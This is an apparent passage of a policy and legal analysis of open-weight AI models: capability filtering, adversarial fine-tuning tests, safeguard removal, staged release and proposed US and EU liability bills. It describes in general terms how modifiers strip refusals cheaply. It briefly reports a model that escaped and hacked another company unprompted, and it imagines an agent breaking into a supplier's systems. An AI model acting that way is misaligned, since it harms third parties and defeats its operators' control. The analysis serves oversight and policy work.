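As Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept ordinary coding tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. To pass a task, a model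 had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

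The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57 points higher without the removal, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of one generation's progress.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares it to a model that Anthropic introduced in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small network, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, and neither model broke into the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the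 tasks, so AISI did not need to modify or trick it.

Timing may explain part of the weak effect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so its filtering could affect only the later stages. The bigger reason is probably that hacking and programming overlap. Moonshot could have removed more data, but at some point that would have damaged the coding skills people want the model for.

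A partial measure can thus have a measurable effect and still leave most of the danger in place. In the invented case, both experts agreed that A's precautions would have halved the chance of an attack. Moonshot's figures suggest that is too high for filtering alone. If we crudely assume that the chance of an attack falls in proportion to the tasks solved, filtering would cut it by about a tenth. Even on the hospitals' estimate of a 10% chance, this would avoid only about $2 million of expected loss, so A would be careless to leave out filtering only if it cost less than that. The hospitals would have a stronger argument that A should have tested the model, seen how capable it was and held it back.

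### Testing the model as a hostile modifier would alter it

Developers often test only the version they plan to publish, and *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests, warns that this can make safeguards look stronger than they are. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

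The team first reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser to help, and in hacking, with 264 puzzles from security competitions.

In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and lost on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model was generally stronger than the other open-weight models, but usually only slightly. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

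OpenAI used these results to decide whether to publish the model. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. An internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

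This is the best published example of such a test, but it has limits. OpenAI was evaluating its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the scores further. They also did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Attackers can also use methods invented after the release, which no pre-release test can include.

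Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. A developer could cite this as industry custom, but a court held tugboat owners liable for going without radios even though that was customary. Small laboratories could more plausibly point to cost, since few can spend millions on attacking their own models. Even so, a laboratory that can train a model can usually afford to remove its refusals and rerun the dangerous-capability tests.

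### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Nobody has built a safeguard that stays in a model's weights however someone modifies them, and modifiers can remove the safeguards in released models cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of durable safeguards often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the same safeguards, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a safeguard lasted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove it.

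The strongest work of 2026 has done more to measure this problem than to solve it. *TamperBench* runs several kinds of tampering on the same model, which makes it harder for a developer to report only the attack that its safeguard survives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cites the 2025 result on filtering and repeats the limit of several hundred steps for methods that try to make a trained model forget. A pilot of a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, reported in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), found almost no guardrails left in open-weight models altered to stop refusing.

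*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. It cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning services do carry this risk, but a company that sells one can still screen what customers submit or shut the service down.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

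A developer can first give the model to a few testers, then offer it to the public on its own servers, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. The developer can reverse any mistake until it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI did a short version of this. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced hosted access in October and promised the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. AISI published its results about a month after that. A hosted stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for outsiders to find problems and the developer is willing to cancel the release when they do.

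Casper and colleagues also examine technical compromises between open and closed release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, tying the model to particular hardware, or encrypting it. None is ready for large models. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and the encryption methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice, while K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

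Withholding the weights is much more reliable, as long as nobody steals them. But the public loses more than with any other measure, because it doesn't get the benefits of open weights. A developer can withhold the weights temporarily, and can publish a weaker model instead.

How much a developer's restraint improves safety depends on what other models are available. According to Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open-weight model was already slightly better at hacking than the released K3.1 Pro, so an attacker without K3.1 Pro could have used DeepSeek's. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One developer's restraint therefore delays attackers by months at most, unless its competitors also hold back.

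### What remains possible after release

Publication ends most of the developer's options:

| Action | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the model | Yes | No, because existing copies keep working |
| Force an update | Yes | No, because users can keep the old version |
| Monitor use | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
| Cut off a user | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
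| Warn users and likely victims | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a safer successor | Yes | Yes, alongside the old version |
| Ask hosts to remove copies | Rarely needed | Yes, but private copies remain |

Warnings have a drawback, because telling hospitals what a model can do to their networks also tells criminals.

Requests to hosts may be more effective than they seem, at least for the largest models. Few people own enough hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most would have to rent hardware or pay someone else to run the model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that American law can reach the platforms that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them, even if it cannot reach every user.

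A licence can give the developer some influence over hosts too. TechInformed reports that the licence for the earlier Kimi K3 requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to watch for abuse and block abusive customers. However, the K3 licence doesn't require an agreement for internal use, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

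### What counts as reasonable care today

On this evidence, a court or regulator could fairly expect a well-funded developer of a highly capable model to test a maliciously fine-tuned version before publishing the weights, at least for biological weapons and hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also treats such testing as necessary for assessing the worst case. Where dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, as seems true of much weapons-related biology, the developer should filter it out thoroughly and measure how well the filtering worked. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published, which would be a useful requirement and easy to meet. It also seems reasonable to host the model before release for long enough that outsiders can test it. If the tests show that the model would give attackers a serious new ability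 and no safeguard reduces it, reasonable care means not publishing the weights.

It would be unfair to demand safeguards that nobody can remove, because they do not exist. Whether it would be fair to demand refusal training is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards, so refusals still stop some misuse, though not by determined attackers. Moonshot had notice of the problem in July 2026, when British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks, as The Decoder reported. The successor Moonshot launched three months later refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A court could well conclude that Moonshot skipped an inexpensive precaution after a warning, but the hospitals would still have to show that refusals would have stopped an attacker like D.

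Experts disagree about how far the law should require safeguards that people can remove. MacCarthy would hold open-weight models to the same safety reviews as closed ones and ban those that fail, arguing that developers should not omit safeguards just because people can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting distribution does not fix the underlying weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. MacCarthy is right that imperfect safeguards can be worth having, but a review that tested only the unmodified model would make it seem safer than it is.

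They also disagree about the baseline for judging a release. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), and says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But Anthropic monitors the use of Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, so publishing a model of similar ability without those controls gives attackers a capability they did not have before. Comparing a release only with other open-weight models avoids this mistake, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any developer taking a large step.

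The benefit to defenders is the hardest part to measure. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. If so, removing the model's hacking skills also makes it less useful to the hospitals' own security staff. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model like K3.1 Pro, and a court applying the Hand formula would need at least a rough answer.

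## What would new liability statutes change?

Under existing American law, the hospitals in the invented case would probably recover nothing from A. Several proposals would make it easier to hold A responsible despite D's crime, and under the strictest, the hospitals would not have to prove that A was careless. They would still have to show that A's model caused the damage, so even the strictest proposal would not help them much if D could have used another model. Other proposals would instead protect developers that meet certain conditions.

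### Strict liability for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 along with a milder bill on product liability. The ARCH Act would declare that developing and releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, is an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting and carries strict liability under American law. Courts probably wouldn't extend this treatment to AI developers on their own. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that they have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

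The bill would apply only if a model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run would be liable. A company that manages such a developer's day-to-day AI work would also count as a developer, which makes it harder for a parent company to avoid liability by using a poorly funded subsidiary.

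Under a separate clause, a developer that releases open weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of the weights, or of any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of the release.

It is unclear whether this clause widens or narrows the developer's liability. The bill's general rule makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, foreseeable or not, with no time limit that runs from release. The bill also makes everyone in the "chain of development" jointly liable for a derived model, including the developer of the base model. Someone harmed in the sixth year after release would therefore sue under the general rule, and the developer would argue that the specific clause on open weights overrides it. If the developer is right, a company that publishes its weights faces less liability than one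 that keeps them on its own servers. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, presents the clause as a responsibility that open releases carry. A legislature that adopts the bill should add a sentence saying whether the clause overrides the general rule.

The harm must occur within the five years, but victims can sue up to six years after they discovered the injury or should have. A developer that published weights in January 2027 could therefore be sued until December 2037 over an attack in December 2031. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

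The ARCH Act exempts nearly everyone else, including hosts, deployers, users and universities, although they remain liable under other laws. B, who deliberately removed the safeguards, would also owe nothing under the Act unless B had carried out an enormous training run. The developer who put the safeguards in could owe all the damages.

### Treating models as products

The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms, but the claimant must show that the model was defective. It would define a frontier model as a product and its outputs as part of that product. In most product cases, this would defeat the argument that a model's outputs, like the contents of a mushroom guide, are not a product. Defendants could still raise the First Amendment, which a state statute cannot override.

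Under this bill, the developer is the manufacturer unless someone else has made a "substantial alteration". The developer must prove that the alteration caused the harm and changed the model in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update. Routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

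That last exclusion leaves developers of open-weight models with very little of the defence. Every competent developer knows that modifiers can strip refusals cheaply, so A could not rely on the fact that B had done so. The defence might help a developer that thoroughly filtered weapons-related biology out of its training data if a modifier then spent heavily on retraining the model in the subject. Even then, the claimant would cite published research showing that this can be done. The EU directive's definition of a substantial modification creates a similar problem.

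The bill then lists what a court must consider when deciding whether a model was defective. Some of the list fits open weights well, such as whether the developer tested what happens when someone removes the safeguards by fine-tuning, "where weights are or may be released". Other items describe a hosted service, such as real-time monitoring and the ability to halt the model. Even a careful developer cannot provide these after publishing the weights.

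The same mismatch affects the rules on records. Developers must keep records, including logs of how the model behaved, for at least six years, and a court may draw an adverse inference against a developer that cannot produce them. A has no logs of what D did, and the bill leaves the court to decide whether to hold that against A.

The bill applies to harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. A company running a risky old model on its own servers could shut it down in the 90 days between enactment and the law's start, but a developer that published the same model years ago could not withdraw it.

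The product bill covers more parties than the ARCH Act. Hosts that distribute models in the course of business can be jointly liable with the developer, to the extent that their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. C would reply that Section 230 is federal law and overrides any conflicting state statute. The bill also defines a frontier developer as someone who either passed the compute threshold or "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, whereas the ARCH Act requires both. This broader definition could cover a small firm that modifies other people's models.

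The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do something similar at the federal level for a much wider range of systems. According to Tech Justice Law, it classifies AI systems as products and lets people sue under federal law for harm they cause. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the text to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, so support for the idea is not limited to one party. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or a product that was unreasonably dangerous from the start. They would have to prove causation, but PolicyRisk notes that the bill treats violations of safety law as defects and sometimes lets a court infer a defect from the incident itself.

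The AI LEAD Act would limit a developer's strict liability if a deployer made a major unauthorised change to an AI system. The deployer could then be liable for the change, although National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent.

The word "unauthorised" is a problem for open weights because most open licences authorise everyone to change the model. A developer could try to regain the protection by adding a licence clause that forbids removing safeguards. Such a clause would be easy to add but would not stop someone like B, so a developer's liability for a cyberattack should not depend on it.

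Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill deals more directly with people who modify models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that a deployer who substantially modifies a product, or intentionally misuses it, would count as a developer. If the original developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, each could have to pay for all of it. The draft also covers financial harm, which could include the lost revenue that hospitals find hard to recover in negligence suits.

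| Proposal | Who could pay | Harm covered | What the claimant must show | Effect of a modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes | Causation and, for released weights, a foreseeable harm | The original developer stays liable |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, hosts and deployers | Whatever state product law compensates | A defect and causation | The developer stays liable unless it proves that an unforeseeable change caused the harm |
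| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Harm from AI systems of many kinds | Carelessness, a defect or a broken promise, and causation | A major unauthorised change by a deployer limits the developer's strict liability |
| Blackburn draft | Developers and deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and property damage | Carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | A deployer who makes a substantial change counts as a developer |

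### Liability for what AI agents do

The bills of autumn 2026 are mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Lawmakers were responding to an incident, recounted by Ramakrishnan, in which a model that a company was using internally escaped and hacked into another company without anyone telling it to.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded with a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The liability would be criminal as well as civil. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the sponsors' argument that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Both the developer and the operator can monitor a hosted agent, but only the operator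 can monitor one that runs on open weights, so a fair rule would have to judge the developer on what it did before release. This matters most for criminal liability, because prison is a severe penalty for failing to control a model after giving up control of it.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The hospitals are such third parties. They never agreed to anyone's terms of use and had no chance to choose a safer model.

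The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would create new federal powers to test and block models. The discussion draft, from Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, appeared on 2 December 2026, two weeks after they announced its outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the draft's regime "ambitious" and warn that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

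A rule about unintended actions probably wouldn't cover D's attack, because D intended it. The rule better fits a case where a deployer builds a purchasing agent on A's weights and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get a lower price. Because nobody asked the agent to do this, the supplier could sue A without having to show which precaution A had skipped.

The draft's effect on open weights would also depend on whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else fine-tunes it, and the case for counting it depends on the modification. If someone trains the model to attack computers, it would be strange to call the resulting attack unintended. But if a hospital adapts a model to its own records, unknowingly weakens the safeguards, and the model then does something destructive, nobody intended it, and the original developer may be the only defendant with money. A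 final text should address these two situations separately.

### Proposals that narrow liability

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would shield frontier developers from liability for the disasters that the ARCH Act targets, provided they had published their safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It uses nearly the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage.

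Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so the shield would protect a developer that was merely careless. It would also protect one that never looked for the risk, provided it had published the required documents. Publication is a weak condition for such a large benefit, because a developer could accurately describe a mediocre testing programme and keep its immunity.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is much narrower. It covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, and would limit the developer's liability if the developer is open about how the system works. NBC News reports that the professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and that developers would get no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. This makes sense when a trained and insured person checks the model's output before it affects anyone. The invented case has no such person,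 so the RISE Act would not help A.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A federal duty of care would leave the hospitals worse off if it displaced a stronger state statute and gave them no right to sue. But Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would displace stronger state laws.

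### Europe's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 as a companion to the revised Product Liability Directive. It would have kept the fault requirement but made fault and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had shown fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

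The withdrawal matters for the invented case because the Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons. The abandoned proposal would have helped any claimant with a fault-based claim, including a German hospital as well as a German patient. That help may have been limited, because its strongest disclosure rules applied to systems that EU law classes as high-risk based on their use, and a general-purpose model that anyone can download does not automatically qualify.

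Calls for European legislation on AI liability had resumed by October 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the case for a renewed European approach. Jahangir points to recent incidents with AI agents, which have raised the question of who pays when a system causes harm during testing, before it is sold. The Product Liability Directive would not cover that case because it applies to products on the market. Opponents of the original proposal had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act were enough, and that Europe should see how they worked before adding more rules. That argument is fairly good for accidents involving consumers, but it does not help a business that suffers the same accident.

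### The invented case under three designs

Under the ARCH Act, the hospitals would first have to meet one of the harm thresholds. Their $200 million of damage is far below $1 billion, and nobody has shown that 100 people died, so they would have to argue that the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill's definition includes assets whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on a state's public health. A large hospital network could reasonably claim to meet that definition, but a small clinic could not. A must also have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

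If the hospitals overcome these obstacles, they no longer have to prove much of what a negligence case requires, including that A was careless. B's and D's acts do not free A from liability if the resulting harm was foreseeable, and A's own model card may prove that it was. A would still argue that D could have used another developer's model, and the bill does not specify how a court should treat that argument. If A loses, it could owe the full $200 million, compared with $20 million in the earlier example of a state that limits each defendant to its own share. Under the bill, A could recover part of the money only from other responsible developers, which excludes B because it is not a frontier developer.

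Under the AI LEAD Act, the trial would centre on the model's design. The hospitals might argue that safeguards a stranger can remove for a few dollars are a defective design. A would challenge them to name a better design, and at present none would have stopped B. The hospitals could answer that the safer alternative was to filter the training data or not to release the weights, although a court might not count a decision not to release as a design. The parties would then argue over whether B was a deployer and whether A's licence had authorised B's change. If the change counted as unauthorised, the hospitals would have to rely mainly on A's carelessness, and the statute would have changed their case only slightly.

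SB 3444 would leave the hospitals with the same claims as before, because a $200 million loss is too small to trigger the shield. If D had instead done $2 billion of damage and the attack had met the bill's other conditions, A would owe nothing, provided it had published its reports and had not been reckless. The victims would then be left with less than after the $200 million attack. The ARCH Act has the opposite discontinuity, since a developer becomes strictly liable once a disaster crosses its threshold.

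### Does strict liability make developers more careful?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who thinks tort law should be the centrepiece of AI governance, is the leading academic advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. As Ramakrishnan reports his argument, a developer is liable under negligence law only if it skipped a reasonable precaution. When a model causes harm through behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, no such precaution was available, so the victims bear the loss. Weil adds that even when a developer skipped a test, the victims may be unable to show that the test would have prevented their injury. Strict liability avoids both problems. It also makes the developer count the whole expected harm when it decides whether to release a model at all.

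The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove fault in decisions made inside a few laboratories. With open weights, the victims' experts can examine the model, but they still cannot see the training data, the test results or the emails recording the decision to publish it.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence and disputes Weil's account of it. A court can find that the release itself was careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Making the drug carefully is no defence. A developer that said it could not prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would likewise invite the jury to ask why it released the model.

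On causation, Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident then happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. That reasoning would help the hospitals if A had skipped a test and nobody could say for certain what it would have found. It would help much less against the argument about other models, because the evidence may clearly show that D had alternatives.

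Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it covers too many cases. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, hardly anyone thinks the developer should be liable just because the model taught well. If a university obtains a model's weights, carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is hurt, the university should be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university.

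Weil replies that if a useful activity produces benefits the developer cannot collect, the government should subsidise the activity rather than excuse the developer from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a subsidy for AI development in general would not change a developer's decision about a particular ability. If a piece of code is usually harmless but occasionally helps a criminal, a strictly liable developer still has reason to stop its model from writing it, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for that specific ability would help, and no government is likely to design thousands of these.

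The ARCH Act avoids many of these examples because it covers only catastrophes, not harms like a stolen wallet. Liability depends on the size of the disaster, so nobody has to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Still, a developer that had tested thoroughly, filtered its data and consulted outsiders would owe as much after a disaster as one that had done nothing. That may be justified for the largest harms, to compensate the victims, but it is an odd way to encourage care.

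### Developers that cannot pay

A developer cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and reduces the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and more expensive programmes reduce it further. The last two columns of the table below show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss, first for everyone and then for the company alone, assuming strict liability.

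| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the company does best with the basic one, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $5 billion and others bear the remaining $195 billion.

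Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company more reason to be careful, because enough care can save it from bankruptcy. That holds if a court would excuse a company that had adopted the advanced programme. The company could then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million of the basic programme. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would do better to keep the basic programme and accept a 1% risk of ruin. Negligence therefore works best when the required precautions are affordable, and neither rule gives a company a reason to consider losses it will never have to pay.

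The problem can get worse after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may take wild risks in the meantime, since only a huge success would save it. An AI company might rush out an even more dangerous model.

Weil's answer includes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. Courts would impose them in smaller cases that the developer can afford, when the accident shows that the developer risked something much larger. If a model damages one hospital, for example, the accident might show that it could have shut down hundreds. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But juries would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have not happened, and the two experts in the invented case already differed tenfold over a disaster that had happened.

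Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would at least guarantee victims some money. An insurer might also insist on testing before it agreed to cover a release. Neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills requires a developer to hold insurance or reserves. This is a serious omission in the ARCH Act, under which property damage alone qualifies only if it exceeds $1 billion. A developer with $50 million in the bank could pay only a small part of a judgment that large.

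Open weights would be hard to insure, though. As Ramakrishnan notes, foundation models have so many possible uses that their risks are difficult to foresee and therefore to insure. Under most policies, the insurer can raise the price or cancel the cover if the customer becomes careless, but an insurer of published weights has that influence only before release. Afterwards, the danger depends on what other people do with the weights, and cancelling the policy would not reduce it. The insurer would have to charge in advance for several years of unknown misuse, and might refuse to offer cover.

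Nuclear power is one precedent. American reactor operators must buy the private insurance available, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund up to a legal limit. A similar fund for AI developers would spread a loss that no single company could bear. It would also need a reliable list of members. The government knows who runs every reactor, but it may not know who all the AI developers are, because anyone with enough computing power can publish weights from any country and under any name.

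### Should liability follow control?

The ARCH Act only partly follows Buytaert's principle that each party should answer for what it controls. It places liability on the developer, who has nearly total control before release, but exempts everyone who has control later. If someone warns C that B's version is helping criminals, C can take the files down that day, but the ARCH Act gives it no new reason to do so. The institute's product bill does, as far as Section 230 permits. The Blackburn draft is better than either bill at reaching a commercial firm that modifies and deploys a model.

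Some people in the industry draw a different conclusion from the same principle. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability belongs with particular applications and not with the general technology underneath them. Ramakrishnan rejects this as indefensible in law and in principle. Ng's position does seem to overlook the developer's release of the model. A deployer controls how it uses a model, but not what the developer trained it to do or whether the developer tested it. When D runs the model directly, there is no application to which liability could attach.

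If liability follows control, a modifier's liability should also match what the modifier changed. B removed the model's refusals and should answer for that, but it was A who taught the model to hack. Under a new statute, courts could decide separately whether the developer was careless to publish a model with those abilities, given that someone would strip its refusals, and whether the modifier made harm more likely. Each could then be held liable for its own contribution. The institute's product bill comes close to this by setting out how courts should divide the loss among defendants, but it also lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them, so A could still have to pay B's share. Without that rule, victims would not receive the modifier's share whenever the modifier was anonymous. No rule can both spare A from paying B's share and guarantee that the hospitals receive it,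 unless an insurer or the state covers the gap.

### Liability and the incentive not to know

When a developer tests its model for danger, the results can help victims prove that the model caused their injury and that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that cares mainly about its legal exposure may therefore prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan notes that this is a familiar problem with toxic chemicals, where regulators can at least order companies to run tests. The problem is worse in AI because nearly all of the expertise is inside the companies, and society depends on them to discover the risks.

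If D attacks through A's hosted service, A's logs may show exactly what happened, but if D uses a downloaded copy of the weights, the hospitals may never learn which model was involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims could identify the model in 90% of attacks through a hosted service but only 30% of attacks with downloaded weights. A strictly liable developer would then expect to pay $180 million for each hosted attack of D's size and $60 million for each attack with downloaded weights. Publishing the weights would cut the developer's expected liability per attack by two-thirds, even though it gives up all control over misuse.

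The same incentive exists under negligence, but if the hospitals do trace the attack, a jury can treat the decision to publish as careless. The developer is more likely to lose if it chose the more dangerous kind of release without a good reason. Under strict liability, its reasons don't affect whether it must pay. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence can be worse in another respect, since a developer that avoids learning about a risk leaves victims with less proof of fault. But negligence trials reveal more of a company's conduct, because claimants have to investigate it. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the resulting damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay.

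Legislatures could increase developers' liability for failing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone after failing to investigate or disclose the harm, or to hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired those experts could be personally liable. Another proposal would penalize a developer for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer had used, if the omission probably led to the catastrophe. This penalty would suit open-weight models particularly well. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harm before publishing it, so a similar company that skipped this test could no longer defend itself by saying that hardly anyone else does it.

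The institute's product bill already contains a modest version of this idea in its rule on missing records. The rule would work better if it distinguished test results from logs of what strangers did with the weights, because developers can keep only the test results. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such penalty would fully overcome a company's reasons not to look for dangers, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate them before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking that they do.

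## What must a developer disclose before releasing weights?

Some governments already require developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish part of what they find. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. Three bills in Congress would let officials stop a dangerous release, but that power would do little for open weights unless officials learned of the danger before the release.

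### California and New York

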